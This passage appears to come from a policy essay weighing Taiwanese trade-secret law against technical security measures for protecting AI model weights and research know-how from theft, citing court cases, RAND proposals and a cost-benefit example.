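Employees' rights limit how an employer can act on suspicion. In a decision on inevitable disclosure, the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court placed the burden of proof on the employer to protect people's right to work and change jobs. Privacy law can restrict monitoring and background checks, and people may leave if an employer watches their private lives too closely. Security rules should also leave employees free to report wrongdoing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection starting at ISL2.

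### Memories and copied files

The best argument for relying on law is that technical security cannot protect an idea that a researcher remembers. An expert in the RAND study suggested that a researcher could explain some insights in just a 30-minute call. Knowing that an approach does not work can also be valuable, because it saves a competitor from trying it. After the researcher leaves, the employer's access limits no longer apply, but its contracts and the criminal law still do.

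This argument is stronger evidence of technology's limits than of law's strength. A competitor that avoids repeating a failed experiment leaves no code or product for an expert to examine. Compartmentalisation, by contrast, reduces what the researcher can remember. Law may still influence an honest employee who wants to know what they are allowed to discuss in a new job, especially if the old employer has explained clearly which methods are secret.

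The best argument for technical security is that a copied set of model weights can spread beyond any court's reach. Known-You Seed suffered a similar loss when two people took its parent varieties and tried to sell them. In July 2025 the court in the civil case held that the company had suffered damage even if nobody had bought any, because it had lost exclusive control over the varieties. Damages could compensate the company but could not restore that control.

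Model weights lose value as better models appear. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms roughly triple the effective computing power available for training each year, while the power of the hardware used for the largest models grows about fivefold, for a combined factor of about 15. A stolen model could therefore fall well behind the leaders within a year, though it could remain useful or dangerous for longer. Preventing the theft protects the developer while the model is most valuable, but a trial will usually come too late to do so.

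That loss of value does not excuse the thief. In the iST case, the engineer argued that the chip information had become obsolete. The court replied that the crime was complete when he committed it, so later technical progress did not matter. An AI engineer who stole a training method could expect the same answer in Taiwan, even if everyone in the field knew the method by the time of the trial.

### Who pays, and how quickly each can improve

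Developers pay for most technical security themselves, and it slows their researchers down and gives them less freedom. Taxpayers pay for police, prosecutors and criminal courts, while a company pays for its own civil suit. Criminal law may therefore seem cheap to a developer, but the developer still has to supply much of the evidence.

A developer may also spend too little on security because it does not bear all the harm from a theft. Suppose the theft of a model would cost the developer $10 million and the rest of the country $40 million, and a $3 million defence would lower the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. On average, the defence would save the developer $2 million, which is less than it costs, but would save the country as a whole $10 million. The government could then require the defence or help pay for it, whereas a longer prison sentence for the thief would not change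 the developer's calculation.

Basic security can improve much faster than the law. A company can quickly introduce the measures for ISL1 and ISL2. By contrast, Chang Chung-hsin traces Taiwan's efforts to protect TSMC's secrets to a draft bill in 2002, and the legislature passed the core-technology offences two decades later. Extending the technology list is quicker than passing a new law, but it does not shorten investigations or trials.

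The most demanding technical defences also take years, though not all need new inventions. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes data centres for running finished models that advanced state hackers might try to steal. The centres would use strict internal divisions, devices that let data pass in only one direction, and mathematical methods for checking the system. According to RAND, developers could build them now with proven technology. They would protect the weights stored there, but not the conversations and notes from which a competitor could learn how to train the next model.

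Technical defences can also fail suddenly, whereas a criminal statute stays in force until legislators amend it. One unlocked port or forgotten copy can expose a model that a company has guarded for years.
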